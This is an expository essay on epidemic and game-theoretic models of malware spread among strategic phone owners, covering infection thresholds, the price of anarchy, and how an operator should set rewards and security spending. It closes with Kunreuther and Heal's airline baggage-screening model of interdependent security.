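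Suppose, similarly, that half of all phones are compromised but owners notice only half of these. They act as if θ were 0.25 and serve 1.63 tasks instead of 1. Each healthy phone then gets infected 63% more often than it would if its owner knew the true θ. With θ held fixed, the mistake lowers the owner's average utility by only about 5%, so owners have little personal reason to find out how widespread the infection is.

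## Where infection settles when users adapt

With obedient users, the participation level in the infection equation is a number that the operator has set. Strategic owners choose it themselves and lower it as the infection spreads. If a*(θ) is an owner's best level when a fraction θ of phones are compromised, the equation becomes

dθ/dt = θ[(1 − θ)βa*(θ) − δ].

A growing infection now slows its own spread, because fewer healthy phones are left to infect and their owners serve fewer tasks.

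### A single resting point

Effective participation is the product (1 − θ)a*(θ). It equals attack-free participation when no phones are compromised, and it falls to zero as θ rises because both factors fall. The infection grows while effective participation is above 1/τ and shrinks while it is below.

Suppose first that τ is at most 1 divided by attack-free participation. The product is then below 1/τ for every positive θ, so the infection dies out from any starting point. If τ is higher, the product starts above 1/τ and crosses it exactly once. As with fixed levels, the compromised fraction settles at the crossing point, which is the unique solution of

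(1 − θ)a*(θ) = 1/τ.

This is Proposition 4 of Xu and colleagues. The only fact about the owners that the proof uses is that their best level falls as θ rises, which follows from Proposition 1.

In the running example, attack-free participation is 4, so the critical infection rate is 0.25. The actual rate is 0.5, so the infection persists. It settles with 12.8% of phones compromised and each owner serving 2.29 tasks. At that point, one more task has a 6.4% chance of infecting the phone, and the owner of an infected phone loses about 2.51, so the expected loss is 0.16. The net gain from one more task is also 0.16, so no owner wants to change.

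Proposition 5 gives limits on how long the infection takes to settle. The bracket in the equation is the proportional rate at which θ changes, and it shrinks towards zero as θ approaches its resting point. Assuming the initial rate throughout therefore gives a minimum time, and assuming the final rate gives a maximum. If half of all phones are compromised when the owners start to adapt, the infection takes between 1.6 and 12.9 recovery times to fall to 15%, and solving the equation numerically gives about 3.7. The operator would notice the change at once because owners would cut their participation from 4 tasks to 1, reducing effective participation from 2 to 0.5 before it climbed back to 2.

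This approach is smooth only because owners can revise their levels at any moment. If contracts were long and everyone renewed on the same day, the owners in the running example would alternate between 4 tasks and 1. At 4 tasks each, half the phones would be compromised by the renewal date, so the owners would all switch to 1 task. The infection would then almost vanish, and at the next renewal they would all return to 4.

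Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, found a related effect in a disease that brings immunity. In their model, people withdraw from contact when they become worried and return gradually. If they instead withdraw and return instantly, the persistent level of infection is stable against small disturbances. When these changes are slower, that level can become unstable and give way to repeated epidemic waves, even without seasonal changes or a built-in delay.

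### When owners cannot see the infection

Nobody in the phone network can observe θ, so each owner has to work out what the others will do. Xu and colleagues model this as a game in which each owner picks one level and keeps it, and they look for its Nash equilibrium.

In the running example, if owners assumed that no phones were compromised, each would serve 4 tasks, and half the phones would end up compromised. If they assumed that half were compromised, each would serve 1 task, and the infection would die out. Their choices would lead to the level of infection they assumed only if that level were 12.8% of phones.

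Theorem 1 extends this to any number of user types, which can differ in how they value the reward and in their task and recovery costs. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which owners of the same type choose the same participation level. The critical infection rate is 1 divided by the average attack-free participation across all types. The infection persists above this rate and dies out below it, where every owner participates at their attack-free level.

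The proof reuses the equation for users with different fixed levels, Σ τwₖaₖ / (1 + τθaₖ) = 1, but each level aₖ now depends on θ. A higher θ reduces each term both directly and by lowering the level that owners choose. The left side therefore still falls as θ rises, so the equation has at most one solution, which exists only if τ times average attack-free participation is above 1.

With identical owners, infection settles at the same point as in Proposition 4. Owners who watch the infection and adjust reach the state that owners with correct expectations would have chosen from the start. Theorem 1 does not show how owners who cannot see θ would form correct expectations. To calculate the equilibrium, they would need to know the infection rates and the preferences of every type.

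The calculation is at least easy for someone with that information, because owners affect one another only through the single number θ. Other contagion games are much harder to solve. In *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion*, Zhang and Kapoor (2025) study people who choose among precautions and infect one another at rates that depend on both people's choices. If those rates can be arbitrary, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists. If each precaution reduces contact with everyone by a common factor, Zhang and Kapoor can compute an equilibrium efficiently.

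### The same output with different losses

The table compares three ways the owners in the running example might behave. The first row applies both to obedient owners whom the operator has assigned 4 tasks and to owners who respond to the reward but ignore the infection.

| Behavior | Participation level | Phones compromised | Effective participation | Average utility per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
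| All stay at 4 | 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| All adapt to the risk | 2.29 | 13% | 2 | 1.51 |
| All held to 2 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 1.83 |

The 1/τ cap keeps effective participation the same in every row, so at a given reward the operator gains nothing from the owners' caution. Adapting does help the owners, recovering about three quarters of the utility they lose by staying at 4 when they could all serve 2.

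They do not recover the rest because everyone doing 2 tasks is not an equilibrium. With no phones compromised, an owner who moves alone from 2 tasks to 4 raises their utility from 1.83 to 2, since one phone among very many does not bring the infection back. Every owner has the same reason to move, but if they all did, each would end up with a utility of 0.50.

An owner who alone goes from 2 tasks to 2.1 gains 0.02. If everyone does so, 4.8% of phones become compromised and each owner loses 0.12. Each owner's increase therefore does about 0.14 of harm to the others combined, an externality seven times the owner's own gain.

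An owner who cuts back from 2.29 tasks to 2 while the others stay at the equilibrium also loses a little utility, going from 1.514 to 1.508. If every owner made the same cut, they would all reach 1.83, but no owner can bring that about alone. The improvement would also be slow, because two tasks is exactly the level at which the infection stops sustaining itself. The infection would take about 92 recovery times to fall from 12.8% to 1%.

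### Does adapting change the threshold?

Xu and colleagues describe the threshold for strategic users as "significantly different in nature" from the classic one. They call this critical rate a constant, equal to 1 divided by attack-free participation, whereas for obedient users it depends on the level the operator assigns.

Xu and colleagues simulated 100 phones whose owners chose their own levels. The reward was 2.2 per task, and each task cost the owner 0.35. A reward of x was worth √x to 30% of owners and 1.5√x to the other 70%. They give the critical rate as 0.12. The infection died out at τ = 0.1 but persisted at τ = 0.2. In their earlier run with fixed levels, where the critical rate was 0.227, the infection had died out at τ = 0.2.

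The critical rate can be recomputed from these numbers. If a reward of x is worth k√x, attack-free participation is k²r/(4c²). This gives 4.49 tasks for the first group and 10.10 for the second, with an average of 8.42. The critical rate is 1/8.42, or 0.119, which matches the published figure.

But the owners in the fixed-level run served only 4.4 tasks on average. The strategic owners were willing to serve almost twice as many, and this difference alone accounts for the gap between the two critical rates. If the operator assigned 4.49 and 10.10 tasks to obedient owners, their critical rate would also be 0.119. At τ = 0.2 the infection would persist among them too, with about 38% of phones compromised. Lowering the reward to 1.15 would reduce the strategic owners' average attack-free participation to 4.4. Their critical rate would then be 0.227, and the infection would die out at τ = 0.2.

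In both cases, the threshold is 1 divided by the average participation when there is no infection. An operator can assign participation to obedient users but can change strategic users' participation only indirectly, for example through the reward. The threshold is constant only for a given reward and given owners.

The rule is the same because the threshold depends on how infection spreads when almost every phone is healthy. Strategic owners then have almost nothing to react to, so they behave like users with fixed levels. Other models of people who react to infection give the same result. In *Networked SIS Epidemics with Awareness*, Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2016) modeled people who cut their contacts in proportion to the infection they hear about from acquaintances and public reports. When infection is close to zero, their equations are identical with and without this reaction. They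 proved that reacting lowers the level of a persistent infection but cannot improve the threshold.

Mohammed and Alsammani call this "threshold neutrality". It holds in their model even though withdrawn people avoid contact for some time. The level of infection, however, depends on how fast people tire of precautions relative to how fast they become worried. As fatigue approaches zero, so does infection, but the threshold stays the same.

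For phone owners, neutrality means that a more damaging attack does not die out more easily. If the recovery cost q in the running example rose from 1 to 10, the compromised fraction would fall from 12.8% to 3.4%, but the infection would persist because owners would take on more tasks as it became rarer. Better foresight would not eliminate it either, because a task carries no risk today if no phones are currently compromised.

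Mistaken beliefs can move the threshold. If the owners always acted as if 17.2% of phones were compromised, regardless of the true share, they would serve 2 tasks each, the infection would die out, and they would all be better off than owners who knew the actual risk at every moment.

Above the threshold, adapting makes a large difference. The next table varies τ in the running example and leaves everything else the same.

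| Effective infection rate τ | Compromised if all stay at 4 | Level if owners adapt | Compromised if owners adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.29 | 13% |
| 1 | 75% | 1.23 | 19% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 20% |

The compromised fraction climbs towards 100% as the infection becomes more potent if levels are fixed. With strategic owners, it peaks at about 21% and then declines, because owners withdraw faster than the danger grows. The phrase "different in nature" describes this contrast much better than it describes the threshold.

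It also makes the compromised fraction a poor measure of an infection's severity. An operator who could observe it would find about a fifth of phones compromised at both τ = 1 and τ = 5, even though effective participation would have dropped from 1 task to 0.2. The amount of work owners are no longer willing to do indicates the damage better than the number of phones out of service.

### Phones that move slowly

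All these results assume random mixing, which did not hold for the slow-moving phones in Xu and colleagues' simulations. Each phone moved to a random destination at a random speed, paused, and then chose another. At low speeds, the participation levels and the compromised fraction both differed clearly from the predictions. Xu and colleagues concluded that such networks need new models, and noted that real people tend to meet the same family, friends and coworkers.

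Two studies of moving individuals with fixed behavior help to show how much movement is enough for the critical rate to match the random-mixing prediction. In one of them, *Disease spreading in populations of moving agents*, Buscarino, Fortuna and colleagues (2007) simulated 1,000 individuals who wandered at random and sometimes jumped to a distant place. The disease brought immunity, unlike an SIS infection. When individuals wandered slowly and never jumped, the critical rate was higher than random mixing predicts, but a few jumps removed most of the difference. When they jumped in 10% of time steps, or twice during an average infection, the critical rate was practically the same as under random mixing. When they wandered fast enough, it matched the prediction without any jumps.

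*Epidemic processes on self-propelled particles* (2022) reports a similar result for SIS infection. The infection followed the random-mixing pattern when individuals spread out quickly and behaved as it would on a fixed network when they spread out slowly. The exact position of the threshold still depended on how fast they moved.

A city where most people occasionally cross town may therefore be closer to random mixing than their daily routines suggest, while a campus or an office may not be. Neither study includes people who react to the risk. If phones keep meeting the same neighbours, an owner's risk depends on how many of those neighbours are compromised, so a strategic owner should respond to that number rather than to the city-wide fraction θ. Owners in a badly infected district would then have reason to cut back while owners elsewhere carried on, which an equation with a single θ and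 a single best level cannot represent.

### The price of anarchy

Game theorists measure the damage from self-interested choices by the *price of anarchy*, which is the best total utility a planner could achieve divided by the total utility in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that self-interest does not reduce total utility.

The phone game has only one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy compares the best outcome for the owners with that equilibrium. In the running example, a planner could do no better for the owners than to hold everyone to 2 tasks. Effective participation cannot stay above 2, and because of diminishing returns, the owners get the most utility from that work when healthy phones share it equally. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.83/1.51, or 1.21. This ratio counts only the owners' utility. The owners bear the whole loss, because the operator gains 8 per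 phone per unit of time in either case.

The price of anarchy rises with the danger of infection. It is 1 at τ = 0.25, where the infection dies out anyway, 1.35 at τ = 1 and 1.59 at τ = 5, and it approaches 2 as τ grows further. That limit comes from the square-root valuation. If owners valued every unit of reward equally and had no cap on their participation, they would keep adding tasks until the expected loss from each one cancelled its net reward. With a high enough recovery cost, they would then gain nothing from the service, much as fishing grounds open to anyone lose their value, and the price of anarchy would be infinite.

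Self-interested people can also have too little contact. *Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion* (Cooney, Morris and colleagues, 2022) models a harmful and a beneficial contagion, such as a disease and useful information, that spread through the same contacts and both follow the SIS equation. Natural selection or social learning gradually moves the population's contact rate towards that of the individuals who do better. The rate ends up too high for the common good when the beneficial contagion spreads more easily, and too low when the harmful one does. In some cases, individuals avoid contact so much that the beneficial contagion disappears. In the phone model, owners always participate too much when the infection persists, because their participation affects other owners only by harming them.

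Zhang and Kapoor derive a general limit for a disease that each person can catch only once. Each precaution in their model has its own payoff, and people choose by weighing that payoff against their chance of escaping infection. When each precaution reduces contact with everyone by a common factor, they prove that the price of anarchy is at most

1.145 × e^R₀ / R₀,

where R₀ is the basic reproduction number under the least restrictive option. The limit is about 4.2 for R₀ = 2 and 15.6 for R₀ = 4. For several populations that infect one another, such as countries, the limit still grows exponentially with R₀, and faster the more they interact. These are ceilings on the possible damage, and Zhang and Kapoor's own simulations indicate that the true values are lower. The formulas do not apply to phones, which can catch the infection repeatedly.

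Fixed networks can produce much larger losses. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) studies a game in which each user either buys protection or risks infection from connected users. The price of anarchy in this game can grow in proportion to the number of users. A central user may be able to shield many others by buying protection, but bears the whole cost and counts only their own benefit.

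Letting users choose their connections as well can lead to much better results. In *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025) study users who pay for links and immunity and who benefit from each user they can still reach after an attack. With n users, total welfare is at most about n². Doubez and colleagues prove that equilibria with at least one link and one immune user fall short of this by no more than a constant multiple of n, which is as good as without an attacker. The result holds for attackers who strike at random, infect as many users as possible, or try to minimize the remaining welfare.

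The price of anarchy in that game can still be very high, because it is defined by the worst equilibrium. When a link costs more than the benefit of reaching one additional user, nobody wants to build the first link, so a network with no links is also an equilibrium, and its total welfare is only proportional to n. Doubez and colleagues also constructed an attacker who keeps welfare that low even in equilibria with links and immune users. This attacker does more harm than one who tries to minimize welfare after the attack, because users choose their links and protection based on how they expect the attacker to behave.

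## Setting the reward

In the Stackelberg game, the operator picks the reward that leaves it best off in the long run, given how owners will respond. Its payoff per phone and unit of time is

(b − r) × effective participation,

where b is its benefit from a completed task and r is the reward it pays. A higher r attracts more work but leaves less profit on each task.

Effective participation depends on the reward r through the infection, and for most valuations no formula gives the compromised fraction at each reward. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues still lets the operator avoid calculating a new equilibrium for every reward it considers.

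### Theorem 2

Let A(r) be the average attack-free participation at reward r. The theorem states that the best reward under attack is the solution to a problem without any attacks in it:

maximize (b − r)A(r), subject to A(r) ≤ 1/τ.

To prove it, start with rewards that satisfy the limit. The infection then dies out, every owner settles at their attack-free level, and effective participation is A(r). If a reward breaks the limit, the infection persists and effective participation is stuck at the cap of 1/τ that applies to any steady infection. The operator's payoff at any reward is therefore

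(b − r) × min(A(r), 1/τ).

If a reward r breaks the limit, some lower reward r′ makes A(r′) exactly 1/τ, because nobody works for a reward of zero and A changes continuously with the reward. The operator gets the same amount of work at r′ as at r and pays less for each task, so a reward that breaks the limit is never the best one.

Xu and colleagues assume in their proof that participation always rises with the reward. The version above assumes only that participation varies continuously with the reward, so it also covers owners who work less once they earn enough.

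The best reward under attack is never higher than the best reward without attacks (Corollary 2). The operator's best payoff never rises as τ rises, because a higher τ tightens the limit (Corollary 3).

### Why less is more

In the running example, b = 8 and attack-free participation equals the reward, so A(r) = r. Without attacks, the operator earns (8 − r)r, which peaks at 16 when r = 4. With τ = 0.5, the limit is r ≤ 2. The payoff is still rising at that point, so the best reward is 2, which yields 6 × 2 = 12. An operator that ignored the infection and paid 4 would earn only 4 × 2 = 8.

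| Reward | Payoff without attacks | Payoff with attacks | Compromised if owners adapt | Compromised if owners keep their attack-free level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 19% | 67% |

Raising the reward from 2 to 4 leads adapting owners to promise 2.29 tasks instead of 2. But the resulting infection keeps effective participation at 2, so the operator pays 8 instead of 4 and gains nothing. Xu and colleagues call this the "less is more" phenomenon.

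They tested it by simulation with b = 6. As they raised the reward, the operator's payoff rose until the infection became persistent. Beyond that point, effective participation stopped growing and the payoff fell. The theorem predicts the reward at which this happens. With the two groups of owners from their earlier run, average attack-free participation is about 3.83 times the reward. If τ = 0.2, the limit is 5 tasks, so the best reward is 1.31, which earns the operator 23.5. The reward of 2.2 used in the earlier run would earn 19, and a reward of 3, the best without attacks, would earn 15.

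These payoffs describe the long run, and an operator that has been paying too much does not reach it at once. If the reward in the running example dropped from 4 to 2, adapting owners would immediately cut their participation to about 1.3 tasks, while 12.8% of phones were still compromised. The operator would earn 6.9, less than the 8 it was earning before, though it would be ahead again after about one recovery time. The infection would take about 20 recovery times to fall to 1%. (A follow-up, *Preventing Malware Propagation in D2D Offloading Networks with Strategic Mobile Users* (2019), lets the operator's strategy change over time, against an attacker who also plans ahead.)

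Owners who adapt prefer the higher reward despite the infection, since their average utility is 1.51 at a reward of 4 and only 1.00 at a reward of 2. Owners who keep their attack-free level regardless benefit from the lower reward, which raises their utility from 0.50 to 1.00 because they no longer work enough to cause an infection.

### The operator earns the same from careless owners

The payoff formula has a consequence that Xu and colleagues do not stress. What follows is a derivation from their model.

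Owners who respond to the reward but ignore the infection always serve at their attack-free level. Their effective participation is the smaller of A(r) and 1/τ, as it is for owners who adapt. The operator therefore earns the same long-run payoff from both kinds of owner at every reward, so the same reward is best for both. This is why the table above has one column for the payoff with attacks but two for the infection.

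When the operator overpays, adaptation determines how many phones are compromised and how much their owners suffer from it. It does not affect the best reward, which depends on what it takes to buy participation, given by A(r), and on how much participation the infection allows, 1/τ. The operator does not need to know the owners' recovery cost q or how far ahead they plan, since neither appears in the constrained problem.

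The real difference between strategic and obedient users in the model is that the operator must pay strategic users to participate. An operator that could order each phone to serve 2 tasks would face the same cap but pay no one, so it would earn 8 × 2 = 16 instead of 12. The difference of 4 is what the operator pays the owners to participate, whether or not they think about security.

The operator therefore has no financial reason to warn owners about an infection. At a reward of 4, a warning that made careless owners cautious would triple their average utility, but the operator would still earn 8.

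The result depends on owners returning to their attack-free level when the infection is gone. If they always acted as if 17.2% of phones were compromised, even when none were, each would do only 1.18 tasks at a reward of 2, and the operator would earn 7.1 instead of 12. The operator therefore has a reason to correct exaggerated fears, but not complacency.

### Buying security and participation together

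By Corollary 3, the operator has a reason to improve security. In the running example, the operator's best payoff rises from 3.75 at τ = 2 to 7 at τ = 1, 12 at τ = 0.5 and 16 at τ = 0.25. Below 0.25 the limit no longer matters, so reducing τ further does not raise the payoff.

Xu and colleagues add a cost J(τ) for technology that achieves an effective infection rate of τ, either by blocking more infections or by speeding up recovery. A lower τ costs more. The operator now chooses both r and τ:

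maximize (b − r)A(r) − J(τ), subject to A(r) ≤ 1/τ.

At the best choice, A(r) must equal 1/τ. If it were lower, the operator could save money on technology by letting τ rise a little, without bringing the infection back. Substituting τ = 1/A(r) leaves a problem with one unknown:

maximize (b − r)A(r) − J(1/A(r)).

The argument depends on weaker technology always saving money. If τ were 0.2 in the running example without any spending, the operator would pay its attack-free reward of 4 and stay below the limit of 5 tasks.

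Xu and colleagues leave J general. For a concrete version, one can use a formula from *Optimal Cybersecurity Investments in Large Networks Using SIS Model* (Mai, La and Battou, 2020), in which spending s on a system multiplies its chance of infection by 1/(1 + κs). The constant κ measures how effective the spending is. If the phone operator spends s per phone per unit of time, τ falls from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 + κs).

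With κ = 0.25, the operator does best by spending 2, which lowers τ to 1/3, and raising the reward to 3. It then earns 5 × 3 − 2 = 13.

| Plan | Reward | Spending on security | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Higher reward only | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Better security only | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Either change on its own loses money. Better security raises how much work the network can safely carry, but owners supply the extra work only if the operator pays for it. A company that gave the security budget to one department and the rewards budget to another could therefore reject both changes, even though making them together would be worthwhile.

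The best reward in this version is 4 − 1/(4κ), provided that this is at least 2. Spending on security is worthwhile only if κ is above 1/8. The best reward stays below the attack-free level of 4 however effective that spending becomes, because extra participation near that level adds almost nothing to the payoff but still requires spending on security.

Mai and colleagues reach a different conclusion for an operator that runs a whole network itself, such as a company's internal systems. The operator chooses only how much to spend on protecting each system, and it bears the costs of recovery and lost work. They prove that when no attacks arrive from outside, the operator never spends more than it needs to reach the threshold at which infection dies out (Theorem 5). It may spend less and tolerate a permanent infection if eliminating it would cost more. If all systems are alike, the paper's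 equations imply that each unit of spending lowers the infected share by the same amount, so the operator should spend either just enough to reach the threshold or nothing.

The phone operator never has to tolerate an infection in this way, because it can also reach the threshold by paying less.

### Getting the infection rate wrong

When the limit binds, the operator in the running example should set the reward to 1/τ, so an error in its estimate of τ causes an error in the reward. The true value of τ in the next table is 0.5.

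| Estimated τ | Reward | Operator's payoff | Loss | Compromised if owners adapt | Compromised if owners keep their attack-free level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 11 | 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.625 | 1.6 | 10.24 | 1.76 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Overestimating the danger costs the operator somewhat more than underestimating it by the same factor. An operator that pays too much wastes money on each of the 2 tasks it gets, while one that pays too little loses tasks that would have earned it a profit of 6. The reverse is true when the infection is mild. At a true τ of 0.3, the best reward is 3.33, and a small overpayment costs 2.5 times as much as an equal underpayment because the operator overpays for more tasks and the tasks it misses are less profitable.

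These are only the operator's losses. Underestimating τ also leaves phones infected, which harms their owners. If it was unsure, an operator that cared only about its own payoff would lean towards overpaying in the running example, and overpaying is the error that harms the network.

Estimating τ from data is difficult. *Adaptive Identification of SIS Models* (Leung, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is often ill-conditioned, meaning small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimated rates. The data may also vary too little for standard learning methods to find the right values. The paper's method works under a weaker requirement, but it uses infection levels as input, which the phone operator cannot observe.

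Owners' caution can also distort estimates of how easily a threat spreads. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* argues that standard epidemic models misestimate how transmissible a disease is because they assume constant contact patterns. *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015) compares a model in which people adapt with one in which contacts are fixed. Both start with the same basic reproduction number, but infection settles at a substantially lower level when people adapt. Estimating transmissibility from that lower level while assuming fixed contacts will therefore give too low a figure.

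The phone operator could make the same mistake. Suppose it pays a reward of 4 and an audit finds 12.8% of phones compromised. If it assumes owners still serve their attack-free level of 4 tasks, the fixed-level formula θ = 1 − 1/(τa) gives τ = 0.287. It would then cut the reward only to 3.49 and earn 9.0. If it instead uses the 2.29 tasks in the owners' current contracts, the formula gives the correct τ of 0.5.

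The operator can also avoid the audit. While an infection persists at a steady level, the number of completed tasks per phone equals 1/τ, and the operator has to count completed tasks anyway to pay for them. If a small cut in the reward leaves that number unchanged in the long run, the old reward was too high. The operator can keep cutting until completed work starts to fall, without learning β, δ or the number of compromised phones. The operator mainly needs patience, because the infection takes longer to settle the closer the network is to the threshold.

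### When infections cost the operator money

So far, the operator's only loss from a compromised phone has been the work the phone fails to do. Suppose the operator also had to pay k per unit of time for each compromised phone, perhaps for technical support. This would lower its payoff at every reward high enough to sustain the infection, but not at rewards that let the infection die out. The best reward would therefore still be the one given in Theorem 2, but the operator would lose more by exceeding it.

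However, the operator would now benefit from the owners' caution. With k = 1 and a reward of 4, it would earn 7.87 from owners who adapt and 7.50 from those who do not. If it paid the reward by reimbursing the owners' own recovery costs, adapting owners would have less reason to be cautious, and the compromised fraction at that reward would rise from 13% to 18%.

All of this assumes that the infection can die out. Mai and colleagues point out that a network under continuing attack from outside generally cannot reach an infection-free state. Theorem 2 then no longer holds exactly, because its proof relies on the infection disappearing once participation is low enough.

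In the running example, suppose outsiders compromise each healthy phone once every 100 units of time on average, however many tasks it serves. At a reward of 2, participation is right at the old threshold, where the network clears new infections slowly. Even this low rate of attack keeps 9.5% of phones compromised if owners stay at their attack-free level, and 4.8% if they adapt. The operator earns 10.9 in the first case and 9.6 in the second, so its payoff is no longer the same for both kinds of owner. It earns less from owners who adapt because they do less work in response to the persistent infection.

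The best reward rises slightly above 2, to about 2.15 for owners who ignore the infection and 2.25 for those who adapt. Some infections now arrive regardless of participation, so the losses from additional participation no longer cancel the whole gain. The best reward therefore also depends on how much compromised phones cost the operator. If each one cost it 10 per unit of time, the best reward for owners who ignore the infection would drop to about 1.9. "Less is more" still holds in that large overpayments hurt the operator, but paying exactly up to the threshold is no longer the best rule.

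### Owners who differ

Owners may differ in what the work costs them or in how much they value the pay. An operator that offers everyone the same reward does not need to know each owner's type. Theorem 2 uses only the average A(r), so knowing the mix of types is enough. The operator can also observe this average directly by trying a few rewards.

A company that pays phone owners to collect data such as traffic reports can offer everyone the same reward or set a different reward for each owner. *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2018) compares the two policies. In its model, owners benefit when their social contacts also take part, and there is no infection. The company earns more with individual rewards, and the advantage grows as owners differ more in how many others influence them. It pays more to owners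 whose participation encourages many others and less to those who are easily encouraged. When the company knows only the distribution of these ties, it has to offer a single reward.

In the phone model, nobody has this kind of special influence, because all phones send out the same number of tasks. A promised task counts the same towards the limit whoever promises it. Individual rewards can still help if some owners respond to pay more strongly than others.

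The following derivation extends Theorem 2 to this case. Suppose the operator pays each type its own reward and the infection persists. Each type k then delivers (1 − θₖ)aₖ tasks on average, less than its attack-free level. The operator could lower each type's reward until the type's attack-free level equals what it now delivers. Average attack-free participation would then be exactly 1/τ, so the infection would die out, and every type would deliver the same work for less pay. The best set of rewards therefore never sustains an infection, even when the operator can tell every owner apart.

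How much individual rewards add depends on the owners' valuations. If all owners have square-root valuations, individual rewards add nothing, even when the owners differ in their task costs or in how strongly they value money. Each owner's participation is then proportional to the reward, and the best reward is the same for all of them. This applies to the owners in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

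As an example where individual rewards do help, suppose a reward of x is worth ln(1 + x) to every owner. Each task has a cost of 0.25 for half of the owners and 1 for the other half, and τ = 4/7, so the limit is 1.75 tasks.

| Policy | Reward for low-cost owners | Reward for high-cost owners | Average attack-free participation | Operator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 11.67 |
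| Individual rewards | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 12 |
| Everyone claims the higher reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.5 |

The individual rewards keep the infection away and raise the payoff by about 3%. The operator pays high-cost owners more because they would otherwise do very little, and pays low-cost owners less because they do most of the work anyway.

In the last row, the operator cannot check an owner's costs, so low-cost owners have a strong incentive to claim that their costs are high. Average attack-free participation rises above the limit, the infection persists, and the operator earns less than if it had offered a single reward.

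*REAP* (2017), which also deals with paying people for data, describes the usual remedy. The buyer publishes a menu with one contract for each type, designed so that each type does best by picking its own. For phones, the menu would have to tie the reward to a participation level. The higher reward of 2 might be available only to owners who agree to serve at most half a task per unit of time. A low-cost owner who took that contract would have a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.64 from serving 3 tasks at a reward of 1, so they would have no reason to lie.

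## Paying for protection instead of participation

Phone owners in Xu and colleagues' model can reduce their risk only by serving fewer tasks. In many other settings, people participate regardless and decide only whether to pay for protection. An organizer who wants a safer network must then decide whom to pay and for how long. The answer depends on whether one user's protection strengthens or weakens the others' incentive to protect themselves.

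### Two airlines

Kunreuther and Heal start with two identical airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. If an airline does not screen, it has a probability p of losing a plane to a bomb it checked in itself, and a probability q of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. A destroyed plane costs L, and screening costs c. (In the phone model, q was the recovery cost and c the cost of a task. In this section they have the meanings given here, except where the phone example returns.)

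As before, screening does not cover transferred bags. Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95, which gives these expected costs, with airline 1's first:

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| Airline 1 does not screen | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, the only danger to airline 1 comes from its own bags. Screening then saves it pL = 100 and costs 95, so it is worthwhile.

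If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 expects to pay c + qL with screening and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. The factor 1 − p is there because a transferred bomb does no further damage to a plane that one of the airline's own bags has already destroyed. Screening is cheaper only if

c < p(1 − q)L,

which is 80 in this example, so airline 1 does not screen.

Whenever c lies between p(1 − q)L and pL, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Both airlines would much rather pay 95 than 280, but an airline that starts screening alone raises its expected cost from 280 to 295.

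The gap between 80 and 100 comes entirely from cases in which bombs would have reached the same plane through both airlines. Screening its own bags does not save airline 1 in those cases. If losses added up, screening would be worth 100 whatever the other airline did.

If the cost of screening rose to 150, both airlines would still be better off if both screened than if neither did, but each could save 50 by stopping while the other continued. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is that neither airline screens.

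### Tipping the others

When screening costs 95, an organizer can move the airlines to the better equilibrium with a temporary payment. It offers airline 1 slightly more than 15, the gap between the cost and the benefit of 80 that airline 1 gets from screening alone. Once airline 1 screens, airline 2 gains 100 from screening, so it starts too. Airline 1 then also gains 100 and continues without the payment. Kunreuther and Heal call such a shift *tipping*. A tax on airlines that do not screen would work the same way.

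How many users the organizer must pay depends on how far one failure can spread. Suppose there are ten identical airlines and a transferred bomb is equally likely to go to any of the other nine. If m of the others do not screen, the benefit of screening to an airline is pL(1 − q/9)^m. A virus that enters a network through one computer can reach all the others, so the benefit of protecting a computer is pL(1 − q)^m. With nine unprotected neighbours, the benefit is 81.7 for an airline but only 13.4 for a computer.

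If protection costs 85, the organizer would have to pay two of the ten airlines before the other eight followed. On the computer network, it would have to pay nine of the ten owners. Both groups have the same two equilibria, but tipping saves the organizer a lot of money only with the airlines.

Some users also have much more influence than others. In another example from Kunreuther and Heal, airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys their own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to each competitor. For airline 3, these chances are 20% and 30%.

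| Airline | Cost of screening | Benefit if nobody else screens | Benefit if everyone else screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 63 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 63 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 162 | 200 |

Nobody screens at first. If airline 3 starts, the benefit of screening rises to 90 for each of the others, which exceeds their cost, so they start too. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. If airline 2's cost were 95, the change would happen in stages. Airline 1 would follow airline 3, raising airline 2's benefit to 100, and airline 2 would then start as well. Kunreuther and Heal call this *cascading*.

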